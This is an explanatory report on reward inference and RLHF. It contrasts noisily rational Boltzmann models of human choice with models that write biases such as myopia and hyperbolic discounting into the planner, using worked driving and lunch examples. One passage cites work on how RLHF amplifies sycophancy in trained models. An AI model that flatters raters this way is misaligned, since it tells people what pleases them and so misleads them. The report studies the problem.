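# Prescriptive and descriptive models of human choice in reward inference

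## What reward inference is, and three ways to model a choice

Reward inference means estimating what a person wants from what they do. The person's "reward function" assigns a number to each outcome, or each step on the way to it, according to how good it is for them. Nobody can observe this function directly, so a computer system must infer it from the person's actions, answers or corrections. Economists have studied the problem for decades as structural estimation, and computer scientists came to it separately. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) survey both traditions and find that they have converged on similar mathematics. AI developers now use a version of reward inference to train language models on people's judgements.

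All reward inference methods need a model that links wants to choices. A commuter who takes the longer road may like it, or she may have misread the map. A descriptive model describes how people actually choose, given what they want, while a prescriptive model describes how they should choose, given the same wants. Researchers disagree about which model a system should use, and for which part of its work.

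### Why not copy the behaviour?

Behaviour cloning trains a system to imitate people, and it doesn't require the assumption that they chose well. Engineers collect pairs of situations and actions, fit a rule that predicts the action from the situation, and let the system follow the rule.

Route planning shows the limits of copying people's choices directly. Drivers weigh traffic against distance, hills, safety and scenery, and they rarely spell out the weights, but their trips partly reveal them. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, published in 2023, describes a system that learns from users' recorded trips over a road network of about 200 million states. A system that copied drivers would learn rules such as "at this junction, turn left". Such a rule is useless without a destination, so the system would need a separate rule for every pairing of junction and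 destination. A reward function instead scores each stretch of road, and most of that score stays the same wherever the trip ends. The paper's system can therefore compute the scores once, store them, and use an ordinary search program to find the best route between any two points. If a bridge closes, the scores for the other roads still apply. In the worldwide driving test, the learned scores reproduced the driver's exact route on 49.6% of trips, against 42.8% for a hand-designed score of travel time plus penalties.

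Economists want reward functions for a similar reason. Denmark has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars, and the rate has varied so little that economists cannot predict the effect of a cut from past behaviour alone. Rawat and Rust describe how a team of economists estimated what Danish car owners want, then computed how they would act under taxes the country had never tried. The economists could also use the estimate to ask whether people would be better off, which they could not learn from a record of behaviour alone.

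*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that demonstrations from one environment do not fully determine the reward function, and that a learned reward function carries over only to environments that are similar enough in the relevant respects.

### The basic terms

Most researchers in this field describe a task as a Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of someone making a series of decisions under uncertainty. The driver can serve as an example of the general case.

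A *state* is the situation at one moment, such as the stretch of road the car is on. An *action* is something the person can do there, such as turning left. The *reward function* r(s, a) gives a number for taking action a in state s. It might subtract one for each minute of driving and more for a steep hill. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. With enough data, an observer can learn the policy, but inferring the reward function behind it requires further assumptions.

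The *value* of a state, V(s), is the total reward that a person can expect from that state onwards. Later rewards may count for less, by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. An action has a value too, equal to its immediate reward plus the discounted value of wherever it leads:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′)

Here P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that taking action a in state s leads to state s′, and the sum runs over all possible next states. In every state, an optimal policy picks the action with the highest Q, which is often not the action with the highest immediate reward. Suppose a slip road takes four minutes and leads to a clear motorway with three minutes left to drive, while going straight on takes one minute now and nine later. With no discounting, the slip road has a Q of −7 and the straight road has a Q of −10.

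The last term is the *planner*, the rule that turns a reward function into behaviour. A perfect planner turns any reward function into an optimal policy, but a real person's planner includes habits, forgetfulness and biases. Two drivers who want the same things will drive differently if one always underestimates how long the ring road takes. Reward inference works backwards through the planner, from observed behaviour to the reward function, so it depends on an assumption about what the planner is.

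### Demonstrations and comparisons

The recorded trips in the Google Maps case are *demonstrations*, in which the system observes a person doing the task. Learning a reward function from demonstrations is called *inverse reinforcement learning*, because ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and finds good behaviour by trial and error. Ng and Russell, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), defined the task as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour, which assumes that the planner is optimal. They also saw that the same behaviour is optimal for a large set of reward functions, including one that gives zero to everything, since it makes every policy equally good.

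*Pairwise comparisons* are the other main source. A person sees two short stretches of behaviour, or two replies from a language model to the same prompt, and picks the better one. The system then looks for the reward function that makes the recorded answers most probable, and developers train an agent to score well on it. This method, *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), needs a preference model, which is a formula for the probability that a person with a given reward function prefers one option to the other. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) points out that the algorithm relies on such a model whether or not its designers state one. If the model fits people badly, the system may misestimate what they want.

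Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat both demonstrations and comparisons as choices from a set. In a comparison, the set is the two options shown on the screen. In a demonstration, it is every course of action the person could have taken. Switching a robot off is also a choice, since the person could have left it running. When the set is implicit, nobody observes it, and the system may get it wrong. For example, it may treat a driver as having rejected the coast road when she had never heard of it.

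### From a choice frequency to a reward estimate

The usual formula for such choices is the Boltzmann model, which also goes by the names softmax, multinomial logit and Luce-Shepard choice rule. The probability that a person picks option c is

P(c) = exp(β · r(c)) / Σ exp(β · r(c′))

where the sum runs over every option c′ in the set. Better options are more likely, and even bad ones keep some chance. This is what people in the field mean by a "noisily rational" chooser. With two options, A and B, the formula reduces to the logistic curve:

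P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β · (r(A) − r(B))))

Only the difference between the two rewards matters. The constant β sets how reliably the person follows that difference. At β = 0 every choice is a coin toss. If A is better by one unit, the person picks it 73% of the time at β = 1 and 95% of the time at β = 3. As β grows without limit, the person always takes the better option. (Economists often write β for the discount factor, which is a different quantity.)

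To estimate rewards, the system turns the formula round:

r(A) − r(B) = (1/β) · ln(P(A) / P(B))

Suppose a driver can take a coast road or an equally fast motorway to work, and she takes the coast road on 80 mornings out of 100. The odds are 4 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 4 is about 1.39. If β = 1, the coast road is worth 1.39 units of reward more than the motorway, and if β = 2, it is worth 0.69 more. We can't tell from these choices whether she chooses carefully and has a mild preference or chooses carelessly and has a strong one, because the frequencies depend only on the product of β and the reward difference. A second choice lets us measure her preference in minutes. If she also takes the shorter of two dull roads 80% of the time when it saves five minutes, then the coast road's appeal is worth about five minutes to her, whatever the value of β, provided that β is the same in both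 choices.

A system rarely waits for a hundred mornings of choices before estimating the reward function. Jeon and colleagues describe starting with probabilities over candidate reward functions and updating them by Bayes' rule after each choice. Suppose the driver would pick the coast road 80% of the time under one candidate and 20% of the time under another, and the two start out equally likely. One trip along the coast raises the probability of the first candidate to 80%, and a second trip raises it to 94%.

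In a task with many steps, the action's value Q replaces r in the formula. The system can then infer differences in value from how often the person chooses each action, but it still has to work out the reward for each step from those differences.

Jeon and colleagues treat β as a measure of how rational the person is, which makes the 20 mornings on the motorway look like lapses. The economists in Rawat and Rust's survey derive the same formula from a driver who picks the best road every day, but for reasons the observer can only partly see. She may have a passenger to collect, or a headache. If the hidden reasons follow a bell-like distribution called the Gumbel (or extreme value) distribution, her choices look exactly like Boltzmann noise. The same data and formula therefore fit both a person who errs one day in five and a person who never errs.

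### Descriptive, normative and prescriptive

Long before reward inference, psychologists and decision theorists distinguished descriptive theories, of how people decide, from normative theories, of how an ideally rational person would decide. In *Descriptive, Normative, and Prescriptive Interactions in Decision Making*, Bell, Raiffa and Tversky (1988) added a third category, prescriptive analysis, for helping real people choose better. They proposed that a descriptive model should match observed choices, a normative model should be an acceptable idealisation of rational choice, and a prescriptive model should help someone decide. Because the tests differ, evidence against a model in one role need not count against it in another.

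Their example comes from a study by McNeil and colleagues, who asked 238 patients with other conditions, 491 graduate students and 424 physicians to imagine that they had lung cancer and choose between two treatments. Of every 100 people who have treatment A, 90 live through it, 70 are alive after a year and 38 after five years. For treatment B, the figures are 100, 79 and 26. One group saw survival rates, and another saw the same outcomes as death rates. In the survival group, 37% chose B, compared with 61% in the mortality group.

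A descriptive theorist tries to explain the 24-point gap. Under the usual normative theory, a rational person's preference should not depend on the wording, because the outcomes are the same either way. That theory does not settle whether A or B is the better treatment.

An adviser still has to help the patient choose. Showing the patient both sets of figures is hardly a neutral fix, because subjects who saw both answered much more like the mortality group. Most subjects who learned that their own answers were inconsistent were inclined to change one but were unsure which. Bell and colleagues suggest simplifying the problem by setting aside the 78 patients in every 100 for whom the two treatments can be matched outcome for outcome. Among the remaining 22, A means 10 deaths during treatment and 12 people alive after five years, while B means one death in the first year and 21 between the first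 year and the fifth. The choice is then close to a simple question of whether the patient would rather be certain to die between one and five years from now or take an even chance of dying at once or living past five years. A patient who prefers the gamble has a reason to choose A. She may still object that the simpler question leaves out something she cares about, such as the regret of learning what the other treatment would have brought. Bell and colleagues take that objection seriously, and they doubt that people have a complete set of hidden preferences for an analyst to find.

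The example is a problem for reward inference because changing the wording reverses the sign of the estimated reward difference. We can model each group as a single Boltzmann chooser with β = 1, though this is crude because the groups consist of different people with different tastes. The mortality answers then give B an estimated reward 0.45 units higher than A's, while the survival answers give A one 0.53 units higher than B's.

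Baron (2012), in *The point of normative models in judgment and decision making*, recalls that three sets of writers, himself among them, independently distinguished normative, descriptive and prescriptive models in the 1980s. He compares normative work to philosophy, descriptive work to empirical psychology and prescriptive work to engineering. Making a diversified portfolio the default pension plan is prescriptive in his sense, because it uses people's known tendency to stick with defaults to steer them to a sensible choice. Baron also warns against confusing the categories. A theorist who assumes that people are rational, and then infers the standard of rationality from their behaviour, will conclude that nobody needs help. The ideal standard can also be bad advice, because the time a person spends trying to calculate the best option may outweigh the benefit of choosing it.

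### Three uses of "prescriptive"

Many writers use "prescriptive" as a synonym for "normative". Małecka (2019), in *The normative decision theory in economics*, disputes the common belief that normative theory "prescribes how people should behave and make choices". In her view, expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk, can at most define rationality, not tell people how to choose. She also reports that economists have never quite agreed on the theory's purpose. Some historians hold that economists used it mainly to explain behaviour until experiments produced evidence against it in the 1950s, and only then began treating it as a standard for rational choice. Others find both uses almost from the beginning.

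For Bell and colleagues, and for Baron, "prescriptive" means help for a real person who wants to choose better.

Recent work on RLHF uses "prescriptive" in a sense that is easy to confuse with the decision analyst's. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, asked which preference model people should follow for their answers to reveal the most, and called this a normative analysis. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues then took what they call a prescriptive approach. They pick a preference model, such as one on which people add up the rewards within a clip or one on which people judge the quality of its decisions, and use training and question wording to move raters towards it. They aim to change how a rater expresses her reward function without changing the function itself. A decision analyst's prescription is good if it helps the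 client choose better by her own standards, whereas this kind is good if it helps the algorithm learn more accurately from the answers, and the rater may gain nothing from it directly.

From here on, a *prescriptive model* is a model of how people should choose, given their reward function, and a *descriptive model* is a model of how they do choose. "Normative" refers only to the ideal standards of decision theory, unless an author uses it differently. Moving raters towards a chosen preference model is a policy about people, and this report gives it no special name.

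By these definitions, the Boltzmann model with a moderate β is descriptive, since nobody would advise a driver to take the worse road one morning in five. As β grows without limit, the same formula becomes prescriptive because it always selects the best option. Bell and colleagues noticed that economic theorists similarly used a model of ideal choosers as a first approximation to real ones.

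## The view that people can be treated as noisily rational

Real drivers sometimes take the worse road, so a model of ideal choosers cannot describe them without changes. The simplest fix is to keep the ideal model and treat people's lapses as random noise. The Boltzmann formula does this with one extra number, β, and most RLHF depends on this formula.

### Why it became the default

A modeller who wants to describe people's biases has to list them, write each one as a formula and estimate its strength, often from the same few answers used to infer the reward function. The noisy model avoids these steps. RLHF researchers call its two-option version the Bradley-Terry model, while economists call it the binary logit, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out.

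The formula also has theoretical support. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that the field should move past the formula, but lists three justifications for it. The formula follows from an axiom that the psychologist Duncan Luce proposed in 1959. It is the distribution that matches certain observed features of behaviour while assuming as little else as possible. It also describes a person who must spend energy to find out which option is best.

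Under Luce's axiom, the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the odds of choosing one option over another do not depend on what else is on offer. Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, shows that this leads to the Boltzmann rule if the odds depend only on the difference between the two options' values. With three options, the odds of A against C must equal the odds of A against B times the odds of B against C, so if a one-unit advantage gives odds of 4 to 1, a two-unit advantage must give 16 to 1. Only an exponential function multiplies in this way while always making the better option more likely to be chosen, and exponential odds give the Boltzmann rule.

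With only two options there is no third ratio to check, so, as Pitis notes, any increasing function of the difference would work. Raters in RLHF usually compare two replies at a time. The axiom therefore supports the logistic curve only if the same raters would also obey the axiom when choosing among three or more replies.

The axiom can fail when options resemble each other. For example, a driver might take the coast road on 80 mornings out of 100 and the motorway on the other 20. If the council opens a second, nearly identical coast road, the formula gives the three roads odds of 4 to 4 to 1, and the motorway's share falls from 20% to 11%. But if she takes the motorway when she has a passenger to collect, she would still take it on 20 mornings out of 100.

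### One reward function, two jobs

In RLHF, the developer uses the fitted reward function in the Boltzmann formula to predict what raters will pick. The developer also trains the agent to maximize that function, which treats it as a description of what raters should have picked. For the driver above, the model predicts the coast road on 80% of mornings and recommends it on all of them. The model attributes the difference to noise, so the developer doesn't need a separate theory of what is good for her.

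Luce wanted to model human choice, whereas Pitis recommends the Boltzmann rule to designers of artificial agents. Standard decision theory gives an agent no reason to choose at random when one option is better. Pitis answers that the freedom to choose has value in itself, and adds an axiom linking how often an agent picks an option to how much the agent would lose without it. At β = 1, a junction with two equally good roads is then worth 0.69 units more than either road alone. Pitis admits that the added axiom is a strong assumption. The reward the agent collects never falls as β rises, so the argument gives a driver who cares only about her journey no reason to take the worse road.

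### How noisy are people?

Developers often leave β out of the formula, which amounts to setting it to 1, or fix it by rule of thumb. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2023) tested whether this matters. Simulated people moved around a grid of coloured squares, with a reward attached to each colour, and a system inferred the rewards using a set of 1,000 candidate reward functions. To measure β, the researchers first gave each simulated person four known reward functions, collected five responses to each, and found the β that made those responses most probable. The system then inferred an unknown reward function from five new responses. The researchers scored the estimate by how much true reward an agent would lose by acting on it.

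When the simulated people followed the Boltzmann formula and were very noisy, a measured β did much better than the default of 1 and about as well as the true value. Overestimating β did far more harm than underestimating it.

Suppose, for example, that a driver values the coast road 4 units above the motorway and has a true β of 0.35, so she takes the coast road about 80% of the time. A system assigns equal prior probability to two hypotheses, the true one and one in which she is indifferent between the roads. It then observes her take the coast road four times and the motorway once.

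| β that the system assumes | Probability it then gives to the truth |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 62% |
| 0.35 (correct) | 72% |
| 1 | 35% |
| 2 | 1% |

The single motorway trip misleads the system. If the coast road really is 4 units better, the formula gives that trip a probability of roughly exp(−4β), which is very small at a high β. The coast trips cannot make up for it, because each has a probability of at most 1 under the true hypothesis and exactly one half under indifference, so it can at most double the odds in favour of the truth. A low β weakens both kinds of evidence, so the system stays closer to its starting beliefs. Ghosal and colleagues prove that, in general, when a person chooses badly, the likelihood of her true reward function falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. They advise guessing a low β when no good measurement is available.

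They also claim, too strongly, that if a person never errs, her true reward function remains a maximum-likelihood estimate whatever β the system assumes. At any positive β, a choice of A over B is more probable the larger A's lead, so maximum likelihood favours a larger gap even when the true gap is smaller. The advice to guess low also depends on limiting the size of the rewards, and all the candidate reward functions in their experiments had the same overall size. Without such a limit, a system can compensate for halving β by doubling every reward. It would then overrate the driver's preferences when weighing them against something else, such as another person's wishes.

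People have biases as well as lapses, and Ghosal and colleagues argue that a measured β can stand in for many of them. They simulated three biases: myopic people gave too little weight to later rewards, people with an "extremal" bias attended to the most intense moment of an experience, and optimists overrated the chance of good outcomes. When the system learned from demonstrations, a measured β improved on the default for the first two biases but not for optimism. For people who were both myopic and extremal, using the measured β reduced the average loss from 0.37 to 0.11, on a scale where 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than acting at random. A system with an exact model of the biases had an average loss of 0.05.

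The method works when the same β fits a person whatever she wants, because a value measured on known rewards then carries over to unknown ones. This was true of myopia. For optimism, the best β varied more from one reward function to another, and at the strongest settings no reward function fitted the behaviour well. Under extreme myopia, nearly every reward function explained the behaviour equally well, so a good fit did not help identify the right one. The method succeeded on two out of three biases in a simple grid, so describing these as "many" biases is generous.

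The researchers also tested seven people, aged 21 to 58, on the same kind of grid. Each gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five reward functions, and the researchers inferred each function using a β fitted to the other four. To make the demonstrations hard, they ran the game at six steps a second and had the player's marker keep sliding if she pressed nothing. Measuring β improved inference from demonstrations but made no significant difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. The gain was largest when the system could choose which kind of feedback to request, partly because comparisons carry more information than demonstrations when people are very noisy and less when people are reliable.

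These participants could read the reward function on the screen, so the study measured how well people pursue a given goal and provides little evidence about errors in judging what they want. Calibrating β also requires people to adopt a reward function on request, and Ghosal and colleagues leave open how to measure it without this step. They caution against forcing robots to model all human behaviour as noisily rational.

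### People who are still learning

A model with a fixed reward function and a constant β does not capture how a beginner's errors shrink with practice. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, ask what an observer can infer from such a person's choices. In one example, a viewer tries many film genres before discovering that she likes thrillers most. The observer sees which films she picks but not how much she enjoys them.

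Their first model assumes only that the person is a "no-regret" learner, meaning that her average shortfall per choice, compared with always taking the best option, tends to zero as she makes more choices. An observer can then do nearly as well as she does by assuming that her last choice was the best option. If rewards are between 0 and 1 and her total shortfall after T choices is at most f(T), the observer's is at most 1 + f(T).

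However, no method can guarantee learning the rest of her reward function. Suppose she picks thrillers every night from the start. She might like only thrillers, or she might like all genres equally. Thrillers are an optimal choice in both cases, so her choices don't reveal which is true. Any estimate must be wrong by a fixed amount in at least one of the two cases, so the total error over T nights grows in proportion to T.

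The second model is a Boltzmann learner, who applies the formula to her current estimates of the rewards while those estimates converge on the truth. The observer counts how often she has picked each option and inverts the formula to estimate the rewards. If her accumulated error grows no faster than the square root of T, the observer's grows only slightly faster, so the observer's average error per choice tends to zero. A similar guarantee holds for tasks with many states. Abdel Sadek and colleagues conjecture that guarantees also exist for two other measures of the observer's error.

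The second model succeeds because the viewer keeps occasionally picking worse films, and how rarely she picks them shows how strongly she prefers the better ones. But the observer must know β, and the guarantee weakens as the rarest choice becomes rarer. The guarantee also requires her estimates to become correct eventually, so it doesn't cover biases that persist with practice. Abdel Sadek and colleagues concede that the model misses people's bounded rationality, since a perfect Boltzmann chooser would have to know every option's exact value.

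### Changing the shape of the noise

Some recent work keeps the idea of noisy choice but drops the logistic curve. Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, lets the probability of preferring a reply be any increasing function of the reward difference, and trains a model without knowing which function is right. He compared three such methods with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method that trains a language model directly from comparisons and assumes the logistic curve. In simulations with 1,000 comparisons each, DPO did well when the logistic curve was correct and got worse as the true curve departed from it, while the best of the new methods did well throughout.

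A small test on a language model showed a similar pattern. Kallus generated the preferences for this test from a reward model's scores, so the result does not show which curve people follow. *Sign-SZPO* (2025) also does not require knowing the curve, and warns that methods based on Bradley-Terry can perform much worse when people's choices depart from that model.

A different curve does not help if no single score per reply can explain the answers. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) notes that people may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A when different qualities decide different comparisons. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives an example with four replies where b beats d 98% of the time, d beats c 94% of the time and c beats b 64% of the time. The raters' log-odds favour one pair of replies over the other, yet the best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores give the favoured pair the lower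 average reward. The example shows that such a reversal can happen, but its numbers are invented, so it can't show how often this occurs.

Raters also differ from one another. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, a score fitted to many people's answers depends on how the developers sampled the comparisons and fitted the model, so it is not a neutral "human preference".

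### Errors in one direction

Random lapses tend to cancel out over many choices, but a consistent mistake does not. Suppose a driver choosing between two roads she likes equally picks the faster one 80% of the time when it saves five minutes. She takes the ring road to work on 80% of mornings because she believes it saves five minutes, but it actually takes five minutes longer. A system given the real travel times will infer that she likes the ring road enough to give up ten minutes for it, and data from more mornings will only strengthen this inference. An assistant acting on the estimate would send her that way even when it took nine minutes longer.

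Zhi-Xuan and colleagues list well-documented departures from rational choice that noise cannot explain, including framing effects, loss aversion, anchoring and misjudgment of very high and very low probabilities. Choosing a different fixed β does not remove the problem, because every positive β implies that the option people pick more often is the better one. In some simulations of biased people, a system with a fixed β did worse than one that inferred nothing.

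Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, keep the formula but give each comparison its own β. A language model estimates the probability D that a rater's answer reflects a cognitive bias, and the method sets

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k · (θ − D)))

where θ is a threshold and k sets how sharply β drops around it. With k = 10 and θ = 0.5, an answer with a 10% chance of bias gets a β of 0.98, and one with a 90% chance gets 0.02. The estimate concerns the rater's answer as well as the question, so someone who avoids a well-known trap still counts almost fully.

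Horter and colleagues tested this on two sets of questions designed to provoke biases, usually marking the biased answer as preferred three times out of four. They report that the trained models chose the unbiased answer more often than models trained without the adjustment. With a single fixed β, the training would have followed the three-to-one majority. The correction relied on the language model's judgement of what counts as a bias, and the researchers used 20 labelled examples of each bias to reverse that judgement where it was systematically wrong. They could label those examples because each question had a correct or least biased answer, which a driver's choice between the coast road and the motorway does not have.

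## The view that actual biases must be modelled

The driver who wrongly thinks that the ring road saves five minutes is at least consistent, and a system could interpret her trips correctly if it used the travel times she believes instead of the real ones. A five-minute saving is enough to explain why she takes the ring road on 80% of mornings, so the system would no longer infer that she is fond of it. Some researchers want to treat systematic errors in general this way. They build the error into the planner, then look for the reward function that best explains the behaviour given that planner.

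*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives the example of someone who smokes every day, wishes to quit and regrets smoking. A model may predict this person's smoking well and still fail to identify what they value. Noise cannot explain the behaviour, because the person smokes far more often than they abstain, and the Boltzmann formula implies that the more frequent choice is the preferred one.

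Biases also matter when a system works with people. According to *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025), agents that learn by playing with other artificial agents, without a model of human bias, perform poorly with people, especially on cooperative tasks.

### Writing a bias into the planner

Evans and colleagues start from a Boltzmann planner and add false beliefs and temptation. To model false beliefs, they have the person plan with her own probabilities, such as a 90% chance that a closed restaurant is open, and update them by Bayes' rule as she sees more. To model temptation, they use *hyperbolic discounting*, in which a reward d steps away counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its full value. The constant k sets how impatient the person is.

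Suppose k = 1 and each step is a day. An offer of $110 tomorrow is then worth $55 today, so she takes $100 now. But $100 after 30 days is worth $3.23 today and $110 after 31 days is worth $3.44, so she plans to wait for the larger sum. When the thirtieth day comes, she changes her mind and takes the $100. A fixed discount factor γ never produces such a reversal, because delaying both offers by the same amount reduces their values in the same proportion.

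The planner also needs a rule for what the person expects of her future self. A *Naive* planner assumes her future self will weigh things as she does now, while a *Sophisticated* planner correctly predicts her own changes of mind.

In the paper's main example, someone is walking to lunch, and the shortest route to a vegetarian café passes a doughnut shop. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that doughnuts give a reward of 10 on arrival and −8 a step later, while the café gives 0 on arrival and 8 a step later. The doughnut shop is three steps from the start, the café is five, and k is again 1.

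| | Doughnuts | Café |
|---|---|---|
| Without discounting | 2 | 8 |
| Seen from the start | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| Seen from the doughnut shop's door | 6 | 2 |

The Naive walker sets off for the café by the short route and ends up eating doughnuts. The Sophisticated walker foresees this, so she takes a detour that avoids the doughnut shop and eats vegetables at the café. The detour is one step longer, but at the start she values it at 1.0, which is still more than she values the doughnuts.

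### Inferring the bias and the preference together

An observer sees only the route, so Evans and colleagues jointly infer how much the person likes each restaurant, what she believes, whether she is Naive, Sophisticated or not a discounter, how impatient she is and how noisy her choices are. They give every combination a prior probability and update it by Bayes' rule from the observed route. Because they write each planner as a short computer program, a general-purpose inference program can work backwards from the behaviour to these quantities, and adding another bias only means changing the planner's code.

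If the walker heads for the café and then turns in for doughnuts, the method infers that she is either very noisy or Naive. If she is Naive, she must like the café more than the doughnuts, or she would not have headed there, but not very much more, or she would have resisted the doughnuts.

A person's beliefs can also explain her choices. Suppose a walker takes the long route to the café, past a noodle shop that is closed. She may have been avoiding the doughnuts, or she may have wanted noodles and not known the shop was closed.

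In a third example, the same person eats doughnuts twice and reaches the café once, by the long route. A model without time inconsistency infers that she prefers doughnuts and treats the café trip as noise. The full model gives a 59% probability that she prefers the café, and this rises if the modeller assigns a lower prior to high noise.

The walker is fictional and has no real preferences to check the inference against, so Evans and colleagues compared it with people's judgements. In one experiment, 120 participants rated explanations of the two café routes after seeing earlier episodes in which the walker seemed to favour the café. They gave the highest ratings to explanations in which she gave in to temptation or avoided it. Another 71 participants wrote their own explanations without seeing the earlier episodes, and they gave false beliefs and simple preferences more often than temptation.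 Temptation was also less probable than these explanations in the model, because it explains the routes only within a narrow range of preferences.

In the example with three meals, 54% of 50 participants thought the walker preferred the café. Evans and colleagues present this as agreement with the model's 59%, but an even split is also within their reported margin of 7 points. The experiments are better evidence that people explain behaviour by specific errors than that the model's numbers are right. Human intuition is also a doubtful standard for a method meant to correct human error, and the paper lists finding a better standard as a priority.

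The method also assumes that the planner stays the same. Abdel Sadek and colleagues point out that this work, like most later attempts to model human error, holds the person's policy fixed over time. A walker who gives in on Monday and learns to take the detour by Friday would need a different model.

### One equation, many biases

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, wanted to know how much the choice of planner matters across many biases. They used simulated people, because experimenters cannot assign a bias to a real person and do not know her true reward function. To cover many biases systematically, they began with the Bellman equation, which defines how a perfect planner values each state:

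V(s) = max over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) · [r(s, a, s′) + γ · V(s′)]

The sum is the action's value Q, and the planner picks the action with the highest Q. Changing one part of the equation produces a particular kind of error.

| Part changed | Bias | What the simulated person does |
|---|---|---|
| The maximum | Boltzmann noise | Chooses better actions more often, but not always |
| The probabilities P | Illusion of control | Raises each probability to a power n and rescales; at n = 2, an 80% chance against 20% becomes 94% against 6% |
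| The probabilities P | Optimism or pessimism | Multiplies each probability by exp(ω × the outcome's value) and rescales; at ω = 1, an even chance of doing one unit better becomes 73% |
| The reward r | Loss aversion | Feels a gain of size x as log(1 + x) and a loss of the same size as c times that |
| The sum of present and future reward | Extremal bias | Cares about the most intense moment, not the total |
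| The discounting | Myopia | Uses a smaller γ, or looks only h steps ahead |
| The discounting | Hyperbolic discounting | Discounts the near future steeply and the far future gently |

Researchers keep adding planners to this list. The attention-aware paper is about people who overlook parts of a situation, and *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (2026) is about people whose foresight depends on their situation.

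Chan and colleagues ran their main tests in 20 randomly generated decision problems. Each had 10 states and 2 actions, and each action led to one of two next states. Three states carried rewards, each with four possible sizes, which gave 64 candidate reward functions. A simulated person with a known reward function and a known bias acted for 3, 15 or 30 steps, and the system updated its probabilities over the 64 candidates exactly, by Bayes' rule.

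The researchers scored the result by *log loss*, the negative logarithm of the probability that the system finally gives the true reward function. The loss is 0 if the system becomes certain of the truth, and ln 64, or about 4.2, if it learns nothing and gives all 64 candidates equal probability. The loss can be far higher than 4.2 if the system becomes confident in a wrong answer, because it grows without limit as the probability of the true reward function approaches zero.

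### When inference is worse than none

Chan and colleagues then had the system assume that every simulated person was a Boltzmann chooser with β = 10, whatever her actual bias. The system could do better by ignoring the behaviour and keeping its starting beliefs. The harm from using the wrong planner was much larger than the differences between biases when the system used the right one.

Their illustration is a grid with a modest reward near the bottom and another reward near the top. A myopic person who looks no more than four steps ahead heads for the bottom reward because she never considers the top one. A system that models her as a Boltzmann chooser assumes that she compared the two and concludes that the top reward can't be much larger, when it may be several times larger.

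Getting the bias roughly right helped a great deal. In many cases, a system that assumed the correct type of bias but the wrong strength did much better than one that assumed Boltzmann noise. In another test, the simulated person looked only a few steps ahead while the system assumed that she discounted the future heavily, or the reverse. The system assumed the wrong kind of myopia both times but still did better than one that assumed Boltzmann noise.

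These comparisons may exaggerate the case against the noisy model, because the system used a fixed and rather high β, and the tests by Ghosal and colleagues showed how harmful overestimating β can be. Some of the damage may therefore come from overconfidence in the person's reliability, which a developer can reduce by measuring β, without identifying any biases. But that remedy failed for demonstrations by optimists, so the argument for modelling their bias explicitly is stronger.

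### How a biased person can reveal more

When the system always had the correct model of how the person plans, every bias except loss aversion had at least one setting at which the system learned more from the biased person than from a perfectly rational one. Chan and colleagues had expected the rational person to be the easiest to learn from. With 30 steps of behaviour, strong optimism (ω = 3.16) was the most informative, followed by the illusion of control at n = 0.1 and Boltzmann noise at β = 10.

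The label "illusion of control" is misleading here. At n = 0.1, the simulated person treats outcomes with 80% and 20% chances as if their chances were roughly 53% and 47%, so she overrates the role of chance in an action's outcome. The researchers also picked the best setting for each bias before comparing it with rationality, and many other settings made inference worse. They showed that some biases help inference at some strengths, but this doesn't tell us whether real people's biases do.

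The explanation is that a rational person's behaviour can change less than a Boltzmann chooser's when the reward function changes. Suppose a driver values the coast road above the motorway by some whole number of units, which the observer doesn't know. If she is rational, she takes the coast road every day whether the advantage is one unit or five, so the observer learns nothing about its size. If she is a Boltzmann chooser with β = 1, she takes it 73% of the time in the first case and 99% in the second, so the observer can infer the size from how often she takes it.

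*Mutual information* measures this dependence. If θ is the unknown reward function and π is the person's policy, then

I(θ; π) = H(θ) − H(θ | π)

where H(θ) is the observer's uncertainty about θ at the start and H(θ | π) is the uncertainty that remains, on average, once he knows the policy. With N equally likely candidates, H(θ) is ln N. No method of inference can reduce the log loss by more than I(θ; π). Chan and colleagues use an example much like the two roads to prove that the rational person's policy can carry no information while the Boltzmann chooser's carries the full ln N.

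The proof assumes that the observer knows every probability in the policy exactly, but a real observer has to estimate them from a limited number of choices. At β = 1, the coast road is chosen on 98.2% of mornings if its advantage is four units and on 99.3% if its advantage is five, so an observer would need hundreds of mornings to tell the two apart.

A driving simulation shows the same effect without random choice. A driver has to merge into the right-hand lane, which has two slower cars in it, while trying to keep up speed. The observer wants to know which of four possible weights the driver gives to speed. A driver who plans seven steps ahead merges between the two cars whatever the weight. Drivers who plan three or five steps ahead also merge when the weight is low, but when it is high enough they pass the front car by going off the road.

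| Steps planned ahead | Information gained | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.696 | 0.690 |
| 5 | 0.562 | 0.824 |
| 7 | 0.004 | 1.383 |

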